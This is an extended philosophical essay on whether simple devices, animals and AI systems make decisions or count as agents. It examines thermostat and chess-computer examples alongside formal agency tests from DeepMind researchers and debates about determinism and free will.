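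A natural solution is to say that the cat has the goal of catching a mouse because something in its brain represents one. This would explain how it can pursue a mouse that doesn't exist, just as an alchemist can search for the philosopher's stone. Tugby objects that simple goal-directed systems don't seem to represent anything. This is a problem for a theory meant to cover every system with a goal, but not for the view that decisions require more than feedback.

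### Serving a purpose and having one

The philosopher Hans Jonas criticised the whole approach in a 1953 essay, arguing that Rosenblueth and colleagues had confused serving a purpose with having one. A hammer serves a purpose, but the purpose belongs to the carpenter. Jonas imagined a torpedo steered by a human pilot whose purpose is to sink a ship. If an engineer replaces the pilot with an automatic regulator, the regulator doesn't acquire the pilot's purpose, and it would be odd if the torpedo as a whole did, when it is still an instrument of the people who launched it.

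Besides pointing to the torpedo's origin, Jonas argued that animals act for purposes because they have needs. An animal must keep eating to stay alive, so success matters to it. He thought nothing matters to a torpedo, which destroys itself when it succeeds. On his view, feedback may be necessary for having a purpose but can never be enough, and we recognise need in other creatures only because we are alive ourselves.

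Sachs's *Naturalized Teleology* (2023) accepts the complaint about feedback machines but not the conclusion that science cannot explain purpose. Some theoretical biologists explain need by how living things maintain themselves. The parts of a cell use energy and materials from outside to keep one another in working order, and the cell falls apart if they stop. This is also a causal loop, but it maintains the system itself, whereas a thermostat maintains the temperature of a room and does nothing to repair its own electrical contact.

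This is a clear difference between organisms and the machines of Jonas's time, and it doesn't depend on anyone's inner experience. But it is less clear that this difference separates things that have purposes from things that don't. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends has a purpose of his own, although he acts against his own survival. Jonas could reply that only a creature with needs could come to care about its friends. Need would then explain how purposes arise, but he would still have to show that they couldn't arise in any other way. Showing that something has purposes also doesn't show that it makes decisions. A bacterium maintains itself and has needs, but it may not compare options.

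### The thermostat's three beliefs

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", went further than Rosenblueth and colleagues. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he wrote that even machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. When John Searle asked him what beliefs his own thermostat had, he said it had three: that it was too hot, that it was too cold and that it was just right. Searle told this story in *Minds, Brains, and Science* (passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air*, 2024) as his favourite example of an exaggerated claim about computers. According to gigasquid's *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks* (2012), the thermostat also has one goal, that the room should be OK.

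McCarthy held that it is legitimate to say a machine has a belief if this gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us to understand, predict or repair the machine. Someone who has the complete text of a program may still not know what state it is in, and simulating it might take far too long. Asking what the program wrongly believes can then be an easier way to find a fault. McCarthy agreed that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat, but he thought a theory should cover the simplest cases too, just as the number system includes zero and one although nobody needs arithmetic to count one thing.

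Searle replied in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that doesn't distinguish between them is false. He asked readers to consider what the piece of metal on the wall would need to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious.

Neither Searle nor McCarthy fully answers the other. Searle is right that a thermostat's "belief" has almost none of the features of a human one, since a thermostat cannot be surprised, draw a conclusion or doubt its temperature reading. But he assumes a sharp line between things that have beliefs and things that don't, and McCarthy could reply that zero also lacks most of the features of other numbers. That comparison has a weakness, because treating zero as a number lets mathematicians prove things they otherwise could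 not, while calling the position of a contact a belief tells an engineer nothing new about a thermostat.

McCarthy also defined a machine's output as a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. To judge this, we use a simplified theory in which we can change one quantity and leave the rest alone. In his example, two ski instructors disagree about whether a pupil would have stayed upright if he had bent his knees. They can settle the matter from a film because they share a theory of skiing, and they don't need to describe a whole alternative world.

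A thermostat with a dial seems to pass this test. Suppose the room is at 20.5°C and the heating is off. If the owner had set the dial 3°C higher, so that the marks were at 22°C and 24°C, the heating would have been on. So if the setting of the dial is the thermostat's intention, turning the heating off was a deliberate action. But a tap passes equally well if we call the position of its handle an intention to let out water. McCarthy's definition can separate deliberate actions from accidents in a system that has intentions, but it does not show which systems have them.

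### When talk of choice explains more

Daniel Dennett placed the thermostat at the bottom of the range of systems to which the intentional stance applies. We can predict its behavior by assuming that it wants the room at 20°C and acts on what it believes about the temperature. But its behavior is hardly "voluminously" predictable in this way, because the assumption gives us only one kind of prediction, which we could make almost as easily from its wiring.

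In his essay *True Believers* (1981), Dennett gave another reason for treating the thermostat as a limiting case. Little about a thermostat ties its "beliefs" to a room. With a different sensor and switch, the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank. If it had more senses and more ways to act, so that it could see who was in the room and order fuel, its inner workings would suit fewer other situations, and we would have better grounds for saying that its states were about this room. He thought there was no point in this series at which real representation suddenly began, which is why he didn't mind calling a thermostat a believer, at least "sorta".

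Under Christian List's stricter rule, describing a system as making choices must explain its behaviour clearly better than any alternative. For List, explaining behaviour by choice means saying that the system has several options, assesses them in view of its goals, and selects one on that basis. We can describe a thermostat this way, but the following table is a complete account of the one described above without mentioning options or goals.

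| Temperature | If the heating is off | If the heating is on |
|---|---|---|
| 19°C or below | Turn it on | Leave it on |
| Between 19°C and 21°C | Leave it off | Leave it on |
| 21°C or above | Leave it off | Turn it off |

Nothing remains for talk of choice to explain, so by List's rule the thermostat does not choose.

List reaches the same verdict on a chess computer, though it does compare its options. He points out that we could describe the computer as a system whose states are board positions, with a rule that assigns one next position to each. This description leaves out choice and, he thinks, explains the machine equally well.

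The verdict is much less secure for a chess computer. There are more than 10<sup>40</sup> possible chess positions, so nobody could write out the rule as a table. The practical way to state it is that the machine moves to the best-scoring position it can reach. But that description includes several options, an assessment of them and a selection, which are List's own three steps. He concedes in a footnote that if we need the scores to define the rule, we may not have eliminated choice. He also says that a system so complex that explanations without choice are not practically feasible could count as a chooser, and a strong chess computer may well be one.

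List can defend his verdict by saying that a chess computer's choices are too narrow to require words such as "want" and "believe", and that a programmer's account of the search is enough. That may justify denying the computer free will, but it is a poor reason to deny that the computer makes decisions in the thin sense, because the programmer is still describing an evaluation and a selection.

List's rule also depends on how good our other explanations are. If engineers found a short formula for good chess moves, a machine that had seemed to choose its moves might no longer seem to. Because List treats explanations as evidence, he can say the engineers would have discovered that the machine never chose. Dennett would find this harder to say, since usefulness was his only test.

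### Who does the guiding

Even in a system that certainly makes decisions, many well-directed movements are not decisions. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed how a person's pupils widen when the light fades. The movement serves a purpose, and a mechanism adjusts it to the amount of light, but the person doesn't do it. According to Frankfurt, this is because a mechanism in the person guides the movement, whereas the person guides an action such as raising a hand.

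An agent can guide something without interfering with it. Frankfurt described a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction and does nothing, but he is still guiding the car because he is ready and able to step in. Frankfurt concluded that a movement is an action because the agent is guiding it at the time, not because of the events that led up to it. This is a reason to be careful with arguments from a system's history, since two movements with similar causes may differ in who controls them now.

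Frankfurt thought that animals can act, as people do. When a spider walks, the spider moves its legs. If a boy pulls strings tied to its legs, the legs may move in the same way, but the spider isn't walking. So an agent in this sense has to be something whose movements can be its own doing, but it need not be able to reflect on what it does.

The distinction is easy to apply to people but hard to apply to thermostats. The iris is one mechanism among many in a person, and the person can want things that the iris has no part in. A thermostat consists of little besides its one mechanism, so there is no larger agent for the mechanism to belong to. We could say that the thermostat guides the heating, or that the mechanism does and there is no agent. Frankfurt doesn't say which, because he doesn't explain in general what makes guidance belong to a whole creature rather than to a part of it. The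 same problem arises for a torpedo that only steers towards noise, since its mechanism resembles the pupil reflex but isn't part of a larger agent.

Some behaviour looks like a decision by the whole animal until somebody interferes with it. The digger wasp *Sphex* inspects its burrow before bringing in a cricket, as if deciding whether it is safe to enter. When the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre kept moving the cricket away, the wasp repeated the inspection some forty times. One or two inspections should have been enough if the wasp was trying to find something out. It looks as though finding the cricket at the entrance simply triggers the next inspection.

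In *Elbow Room*, Dennett used the wasp to describe a common fear about determinism, that we are like the wasp and a cleverer observer could see that our apparent choices are routines too. He replied that having causes doesn't make behaviour rigid. People often notice that they are repeating themselves and can stop as a result, even if the noticing also has causes.

In a 2013 paper, the philosopher Fred Keijzer went back to the original observations and found that Fabre had met wasps that gave up the routine. The story is therefore a fair illustration of how a routine can pass for a choice, but weak evidence that wasps never choose. Fabre's method is more valuable than the moral that people drew from it. We can test whether an animal or a machine is responding to reasons by changing something that ought to matter to it, or something that ought not to, and seeing whether its behaviour changes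 accordingly.

### A ladder of requirements

Much of this disagreement is about how much a system needs before we should call anything it does a decision. The table lists the main requirements from least to most demanding.

| Requirement | What the system must have | A system that gets this far | Who stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feedback | The effects of its behaviour correct the behaviour | An ordinary thermostat or a simple homing torpedo | Rosenblueth and colleagues |
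| 2. Representation of the goal | Something in it stands for the target | A thermostat that stores the number 20 | McCarthy and Taylor |
| 3. Several options represented | Something in it stands for each of several actions | A machine that lists its legal chess moves and plays the first in the alphabet | Nobody |
| 4. Evaluation | It compares the options in view of the goal and selects one | The forecasting thermostat or a chess computer | List |
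| 5. Revision of the goal | It can change what it is trying to achieve | An adult human | Frankfurt |

The writers in the last column did not all define the same thing. Rosenblueth and colleagues defined purpose and never claimed that a torpedo makes decisions. McCarthy's account of deliberate action requires an intention that could have been different. Taylor's account of purpose requires a goal and a belief about how to reach it, but not a comparison with other ways. List adds his rule about explanation to the fourth requirement. Frankfurt belongs at the top because of his separate view that persons, unlike those he called wantons, care which of their desires move them. His spider acts without meeting that requirement.

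Dennett, Jonas and Searle did not treat any one of the five requirements as the point where decisions begin. Dennett thought the difference was a matter of degree, with more to say about a system's beliefs and aims as it meets more of the requirements. Jonas and Searle thought that meeting all five would not be enough, because a machine could do so without needing or understanding anything.

The fourth requirement is the best place to draw the line for decisions in the thin sense. An ordinary thermostat turns the heating on because the temperature has reached a set point, and the alternative of leaving it off is not part of the explanation. The forecasting thermostat turns it on because leaving it off would make the room too cold, so the rejected option helps explain what it did.

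Whether a homing torpedo makes decisions in the thin sense depends on its design. One that turns towards whichever microphone picks up more sound makes no decisions, however well it steers. Suppose an engineer adds sonar and a program that scores how closely each detected object resembles a warship. If three objects score 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5, and the torpedo pursues the one that scored 0.7, it has made a decision in this sense, though it still steers by feedback.

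Requiring a system to be able to revise its goals before it counts as making decisions is too strict. A chess player who cannot give up the goal of winning still decides which piece to move. The requirement also cannot apply to every standard a system uses. To revise a goal for a reason, a system must judge it by some other standard, such as a more important goal. If the system had to be able to revise that standard too, it would need a further one to judge it by, and so on without end, so no one could ever fully meet the requirement.

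It can even be hard to tell whether a machine has revised its goal. Suppose the torpedo turns away when it recognises a hospital ship. We could say that it has given up its goal of sinking the ship, or that its goal was always to sink warships and spare hospital ships, and it has only found out which kind this is. People who abandon an ambition sometimes likewise wonder whether they have changed their minds about what they want or discovered what they wanted all along.

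## Formal tests that separate agents from devices

Someone who sees a torpedo turn away from a hospital ship can only guess whether the torpedo has a goal and what it is. Two groups of researchers, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, have tried to replace such guesses with exact tests. One test compares how well two kinds of description predict what a system does. The other checks whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

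### Two descriptions of the same behaviour

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. A system can be described as a device, by a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, or as an agent, by a goal and the assumption that it mostly does whatever best serves that goal. A thrown stone is easier to describe as a device, because the goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why it follows a curve. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the room is colder than the mark" and "keep the room near the mark" are about equally simple.

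Let *D* be the probability that a device would produce the behaviour we observe, and *G* the probability that an agent would. If we start out thinking that the system is equally likely to be either, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent, given the behaviour) = *G* / (*D* + *G*)

*D* is an average over many possible rules and *G* an average over many possible goals, so we don't need to know in advance which rule or goal is the right one.

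Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves one square at a time around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Treated as a device, the triangle responds only to what is in front of it and the direction of its last move. It can face six things (a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons) and has four possible last moves, which makes 24 situations. A rule assigns one of four moves to each situation, so there are 4<sup>24</sup>, or about 280 trillion, possible deterministic rules. Treated as an agent, the triangle has one of only four goals, each to reach a particular balloon.

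The table shows the results for six paths. Each score is a negative log likelihood, the natural logarithm of *D* or *G* with its minus sign removed, so a lower score means a better prediction.

| Path | Score as a device | Score as an agent | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Almost 0 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| To a balloon by a roundabout route | 83.53 | 72.04 | 0.99999 |
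| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Almost 0 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Almost 1 |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

For the straight path, *D* is e<sup>−18.16</sup> and *G* is e<sup>−11.31</sup>. Dividing *D* by *G* gives e<sup>−6.85</sup>, or about 0.00106. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore 1/(1 + 0.00106), or about 0.999.

The score for running in circles shows how the device description's predictions adjust to past moves. The first time the triangle is in a given situation, each of the four moves has a predicted probability of 1/4. If it always makes the same move there, the predicted probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 3/6, 4/7, 5/8 and 6/9. The product of the six probabilities from 1/4 to 6/9 is 1/84. A triangle that turns at every step meets four situations about six times each in 25 steps, which gives a score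 of about 18. Guessing each move with probability 1/4 would give 25 × ln 4, or about 34.7. The agent description scores worse than guessing because running in circles brings the triangle no closer to any balloon.

Both descriptions also do worse than guessing, which would score about 138.6 on the 100 random moves. The randomly moving triangle gets a 0.92 probability of being a device because the device description fits slightly less badly than the other, not because anyone has found a rule that the triangle follows.

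### What the observer has to assume

The probability that an object is an agent depends partly on what we believe before we watch it move. Suppose we believe that only one in a thousand moving objects is an agent. The straight path is about 944 times as probable for an agent as for a device, but because we started with odds of 999 to 1 against an agent, the probability that the object is one is only 0.49. The starting odds matter less as we observe more movement. The roundabout path is much longer, and with the same starting odds it would give a probability of 0.99.

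More observation doesn't necessarily correct a bad list of goals. We might say that the triangle wants to avoid the walls when it follows them, but that goal is not among the four on the list. Orseau and colleagues reply that "turn right at a wall" is such a simple rule that we don't need to talk about wanting. They may be right, but in their figures they compare the rule only with the goals of reaching balloons.

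The path that changes direction shows how much such choices can matter. If we assume that an agent never changes its goal, this path scores 92.14 as an agent, and the triangle is almost certainly a device. If we allow an occasional change of goal, the score for the same path falls to 30.30, and the triangle is almost certainly an agent.

A test can avoid choosing a list of rules by including every rule that a computer could follow and giving shorter programs more weight. But some of these programs work out the best way to reach a goal and then carry it out, so every agent can also be described as a device, and that description is longer only by the length of the planning program. This limits how strongly any behaviour can favour the agent description, however long we watch it. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run, which reduces the weight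 of devices that plan. They need this correction because the same program can count as a device or an agent. Their test therefore compares how economical the two descriptions are rather than sorting mechanisms into two kinds, and in Adler's terms the result doesn't establish a difference in kind.

A system can also qualify as an agent without working out the consequences of its actions. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose policy network can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well. A huge table of good replies prepared by somebody else would qualify for the same reason. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) makes the general objection that predicting behaviour with the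 intentional stance is not the same as finding the mechanisms that cause it.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes two criticisms of the earlier test. The first is that it fails when a system has very few possible behaviours. If a system's only behaviour is to go left or right once, one binary digit describes that behaviour completely, and mentioning a goal can't shorten the description.

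The second criticism is that the test considers only what a system actually does, so it may mistake an accident for the pursuit of a goal. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as anything could, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The example isn't ideal, because "it stays where it is" is already a very simple description of the rock as a device. The criticism is stronger for complicated behaviour. Suppose a random process filled a table with chess moves and, by a fluke, they were all excellent. The table would play like a good chess program. But if the aim of the game became to lose, a program that received the new rules would change its moves, while the table would keep playing the old ones.

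Kenton and colleagues therefore define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the opposite side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise.

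If the mouse heads right, it can get the cheese by reaching the right-hand square when the cheese is there, or by slipping to the left when the cheese is there instead. Its probability of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it heads left, the probability is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30. The table shows what happens if experimenters change the position of the cheese, the ice, or both.

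| Probability that the cheese is on the right | Probability of not slipping | Value of going right | Value of going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that is trying to get the cheese should switch to the left if only one of the two probabilities changes, and keep going right if both change. The last row would identify a mouse that simply did something different whenever its surroundings changed.

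The mouse must be able to learn of the change, for example through many trials under the new conditions. If the experimenters secretly moved the cheese just once, the mouse would probably go the wrong way, but that would not count against it.

Further experiments can separate what the mouse wants from what it merely uses. If the experimenters stop the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that such experiments correctly identify all the decisions and goals in a system under certain assumptions. One is that every agent always chooses the best policy available to it. Real mice and people don't always do this, so someone who kept up a habit after learning that it no longer worked could look like a device in that respect.

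### Thermostats, designers and trained policies

An ordinary thermostat fails this test. Suppose someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the heater stays on. No part of the thermostat detects that switching the heater on now has the opposite effect.

The result changes if we count the designers as part of the system. If they had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built a thermostat that turned it on when the room was too warm. So the thermostat and its designers together are an agent by this definition, though the designers, being people, would have passed without the thermostat. A thermostat can seem so purposeful because people who understood what heaters do chose how it would respond.

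The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. If the reward were somewhere else during training, the program would learn to go there. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent. Once training stops, the program's policy no longer changes, so if someone moves the reward, the program generally keeps going to the old place. The trained policy by itself is thus generally not an agent.

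This verdict is harder to apply to a program that receives information about changes in its surroundings. A route planner with a fixed program can still choose a different road when it receives a report that a bridge has closed. We could say that its policy has changed, because it now takes another road to the same destination, or that its policy was always to take the quickest open road and only its information has changed. The planner adapts to new effects of its actions only under the first description.

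The definition makes agency a yes-or-no matter, but it doesn't imply a radical difference in kind. An engineer could add a part to the thermostat that checks whether the room gets warmer after the heater comes on and reverses the switch if it doesn't. The improved thermostat would pass the test, at least for this one change, so in Adler's terms the difference in kind is superficial. Systems that pass can also differ in degree. The improved thermostat can adapt to one kind of change, a mouse to many, and a person to changes he has only heard about.

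Including the designers or the training process means testing a larger system, not judging the smaller one by its origin. Whether origins matter to freedom is a separate question.

### Whether agency depends on a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no system is simply an agent or not an agent. They start from a common definition, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that applying any of these conditions first requires a choice, and call a set of such choices a reference frame.

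1. **Boundary.** When a man uses a stick, we can count the stick as part of him or as part of his surroundings.
2. **Source of action.** Whether a system causes its own actions depends on which causes we include in our model.
3. **Goal.** We can attribute a goal to anything. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C may have the goal of setting it to 20°C, and a rock may have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need some principle for ignoring such goals.
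4. **Adaptation.** A fixed rule can produce different actions in different situations. We can call this adapting, or say that nothing has adapted because the rule is the same.

Kenton and colleagues accept the point about causes and illustrate it with a thermometer. An engineer draws a blueprint, a factory makes the thermometer, and the thermometer gives a correct or incorrect reading. If our model includes all three, the blueprint counts as a decision whose goal is a correct reading. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer itself counts as the decision, because the engineer would have designed a different one if people measured temperature on a different scale. Kenton still expects that describing a system in less detail will usually not change whether it contains any agents, but he has not proved this.

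Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that frame-dependence would make agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system. This doesn't follow, since a passenger on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving relative to the track, and both are facts about the passenger. Similarly, a thermostat alone fails Kenton's test and a thermostat with its designers passes, whoever does the testing. These results don't conflict, because they concern different systems.

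The objection is more serious for goals. Abel and colleagues call the choice of a principle for recognising goals arbitrary. If it were, someone could choose a principle that made every rock an agent, and calling something an agent would tell us very little about it. But having to choose a principle doesn't make the choice arbitrary. We learn nothing new by saying that a rock's goal is to seem like a rock, whereas knowing the mouse's goal lets us predict where it will go when we move the cheese. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive or explanatory power might help us choose between frames, though they say they have not yet defined frames mathematically or proved their claim.

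Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goals objectively. One of their reasons is that we can always describe a goal more precisely. A mouse that goes to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. It may also be looking only for something yellow, having learned to find cheese that way. We can answer some of these questions by experiment. If we put out a yellow sponge and some white cheese, we can learn something about what guides the mouse from which one it chooses. However many experiments we do, more than one precise description will fit all the results, so Rajcic and Søgaard are right that behaviour never singles out one exact goal. But we can know that the mouse is after food without knowing exactly which foods would satisfy it.

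They also doubt that looking inside a system would settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to identify a network's task from its internal numbers. The program did no better than chance. This result is a reason for caution, since different networks can do the same task in different ways, but it is weak evidence that nobody could find a goal in a more complex system or with a better method.

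### A condition on how systems process information

Kagan and colleagues hope to avoid these problems by looking at how a system processes information. They divide systems into three classes:

- **Class I:** The system responds to its present input and has no memory.
- **Class II:** The system's response also depends on past inputs, but it always follows the same rule.
- **Class III:** The system's own activity changes the rule that it follows.

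In symbols, a Class III system turns an input *I* into an output *R* by a rule *T*, and a second rule *G* then updates the first:

*R<sub>t</sub>* = *T<sub>t</sub>*[*I<sub>t</sub>*] + noise

*T<sub>t+1</sub>* = *G*(*T<sub>t</sub>*, *R<sub>t</sub>*)

They propose that a system must belong to Class III to be an agent, but that this is not enough. To illustrate the classes, they simulated three devices. The first was a simple switch that they called a thermostat. The second was a memristor, an electronic component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. The third was a memristor with extra parts that adjusted its sensitivity in response to its recent activity. They gave all three the same wave-like input. The switch responded immediately and in the same way each time. The ordinary memristor's response depended on earlier input, but it repeated the same pattern in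 every cycle. The adjustable memristor's pattern gradually shifted.

Thermostats fit the scheme awkwardly. Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although "bang-bang" is an engineer's term for on/off control. A thermostat that switches on at one temperature and off at another has a simple memory, so it belongs in Class II. The simulated thermostat also switched at regular intervals regardless of input, which no working thermostat does. These problems don't affect the claim that ordinary thermostats fall short of Class III, but they make the lower classes hard to use.

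Class III also includes systems that nobody would call agents, such as a light switch that gets slightly stiffer with each use and so changes its own rule for responding to a push. Kagan and colleagues can accept this because they don't claim that Class III is sufficient for agency. Kenton's mouse differs from the switch because its rule changes in response to what its actions achieve, while the switch's rule changes through wear.

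It is less clear that Class III is necessary for agency. Suppose a drug stopped a woman's brain from changing any of its rules for one minute but left everything else intact, including her memory of the past few moments. She could still read a menu, compare two dishes and order one. It would be strange to say that she was not an agent during that minute. A chess computer that never learns also makes decisions in the thin sense without belonging to Class III. Kagan and colleagues could reply that agency requires more than such decisions, but they would then need to explain why the extra requirement is a changing rule. Their classes may be more useful for describing how a system could become an agent than for deciding whether it is acting as one now.

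### Evidence of agency and amount of agency

Orseau's test produces a number between 0 and 1, which is a degree of confidence that a system is an agent, not a degree of agency. Similarly, a doctor who is 90 per cent sure that a patient has a broken leg doesn't mean that the leg is 90 per cent broken.

The triangle made two successful trips to a balloon, one straight and one roundabout. The roundabout trip took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet it gives a higher probability of agency (0.99999) than the straight trip (0.999). The longer trip contained more moves that were hard to explain without a goal, so it provided more evidence of agency. It doesn't show that the triangle was more of an agent on that trip.

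In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure that looks more like a true scale. Suppose a mouse can see whether cheese is on its left or right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction that assumes the mouse wants cheese gives this behaviour an average log probability of 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. A 50/50 guess gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69.

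Although the second mouse's higher score seems reasonable, other results make the measure a poor scale of agency. A mouse that made ten such choices and got them all right would score 6.9, ten times as much as a mouse that made one. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, unless we gave such behaviour a minus sign. The score also depends on what we choose to measure. Any system that follows a fixed rule without chance gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that the score measures how much evidence we have that a system is pursuing a goal, and that a low score may only mean that we measured the wrong things.

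This leaves open whether agency comes in degrees. A mouse that can adapt to changes in both the ice and the cheese may well be more of an agent than one that can adapt only to changes in the cheese. But to show this, we would have to compare what the two mice can do, not just be more certain that one of them is an agent.

### Why an agent may not be free

Even a perfect test for agency would leave open whether an agent is free. Kenton's experiments show whether the mouse would act differently if the cheese were somewhere else or the floor less slippery, which resembles Moore's conditional sense of "could have done otherwise". Incompatibilists want to know whether the mouse could have gone left with the cheese, the ice and its own brain exactly as they were. Passing the experiments does not show that it could, because a mouse whose every movement follows from earlier causes could pass them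 all.

Some researchers deliberately separate the question of agency from that of free will. In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) say that an agent must be able to build a model of the world, use it to evaluate possible actions, and reliably carry out the best one. One of their examples is someone deciding whether to walk to work. She values the exercise at +5 and getting wet at −10, so walking is worth −5 if it rains and +5 if it stays dry. With an 80 per cent chance of rain, the expected value of walking is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, so she should take the bus if that is worth more than −3. The calculation does not depend on whether determinism is true, and Adlam and colleagues say that their conditions do not presuppose any theory of free will.

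The philosopher Helen Steward does not accept the separation. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) reports her view that agency itself is incompatible with determinism, even in simple animals. If she is right, a deterministic robot that passed Kenton's test would not be an agent, and the test would be measuring something else. But her view needs a separate argument, because no experiment like Kenton's could distinguish such a robot from an agent.

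Compatibilists don't need the mouse to have alternatives in the incompatibilist's sense, but most of them also want more than these tests can detect. An addict who hates his addiction, for example, will find his dealer's new address if the dealer moves across town, and will work out how to get the money if the price doubles. He adapts well to changes in what his actions achieve, so he easily passes as an agent. Yet many compatibilists would say he is not free when he takes the drug, because he cannot stop pursuing a goal he wishes he didn't have.

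## The case that free agents differ in kind, and the replies

The mouse that follows the cheese and the addict who finds his dealer's new address both adapt when the results of their actions change. If a machine can do this too, anyone who thinks free agents differ in kind from automata must say what else free agents have. Philosophers and biologists have proposed a power to settle matters that were still open, a body that makes itself, desires about one's own desires, rationality, and consciousness. Each would make a superficial difference if some arrangement of ordinary parts could fully explain it, and a radical difference otherwise.

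### Settling what was still open

Helen Steward argued in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) that even a spider may have a power that no deterministic machine could have. In an article for The Philosophers' Magazine, she explains this power with a medieval distinction between one-way and two-way powers. Copper sulphate has a one-way power to dissolve in water, because in the right conditions it can't do anything else. A woman who can raise her arm has a two-way power, because she can also leave it where it is in exactly the same conditions.

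Steward thinks many animals have two-way powers. One of her examples is *Portia*, a jumping spider that eats other spiders. Two researchers in Australia watched one fail to lure its prey from the centre of a web and then disappear for about an hour. It came back on a rock above the web, let itself down on a thread and ate the other spider. Steward says instinct gave *Portia* its goal, but the spider itself settled how to pursue it. The story is good evidence that *Portia* can plan. But a deterministic route planner can plan a detour too, so it doesn't show that the spider could have done something else in the same conditions.

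Steward's main argument is about what it means to act. Applied to machines, it goes like this:

1. When an agent acts, it settles something at that moment, such as whether its arm goes up.
2. Nothing can settle at one moment what was already settled earlier.
3. A deterministic machine's state and inputs settle what it will do before it does it.
4. So a deterministic machine never acts.

If the whole world were deterministic, the same reasoning would imply that no person or animal ever acts. Steward is sure that people and animals do act, so she concludes that determinism is false.

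Clarke replies in *Agency and Incompatibilism* that "settle" has more than one meaning. Suppose a woman reads about the Kennedy assassination, talks to experts and concludes that Oswald acted alone. At that moment she settles what she believes, because she was undecided before. If determinism is true, conditions before her birth already guaranteed that she would believe this, so in another sense the matter was settled long ago. Both can be true, so step 2 is false if "settle" changes its meaning halfway through. A chess computer likewise settles which move to play when its search ends, although its program and the position already guaranteed the result.

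Steward (2014), in *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee*, conceded that her talk of settling things at a particular time doesn't remove this ambiguity. She now relies on the claim that people develop, from infancy, a concept of an agent as something that can move its body, has some form of subjectivity, has simple mental states such as wanting, and settles some of its movements in a sense that excludes determinism. She regards this claim as empirical and bases it partly on research on infants. There is also some support from adults. List cites work by Carstensen and colleagues (2025) for the view that people ordinarily picture a free choice as a fork in the road.

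But the concept could be mistaken. If physicists discovered that the world is deterministic, we would probably go on believing that people act and conclude that we had misunderstood what acting involves. People still talk about sunrises, although they know the earth turns. It would be strange if research on infants could show the physicists were wrong.

Two-way powers don't clearly require indeterminism either. The *Introduction* (2026) to a journal issue on the subject traces the idea back to Plato and Aristotle. In Aristotle's example, a doctor who knows what health is also knows what sickness is, so the same knowledge enables him to heal or to harm. Fire, by contrast, heats wax whenever nothing prevents it. If medical knowledge worked the same way, the doctor would make his patient healthy and sick at the same time. Aristotle concluded that something else, desire or choice, must determine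 which he does. This account doesn't require the desire to be undetermined, and the philosophers Maria Alvarez and Kim Frost have explored compatibilist versions of two-way powers. A chess computer has something similar, because the scores that identify its best move also identify its worst, and its aim determines which one it plays.

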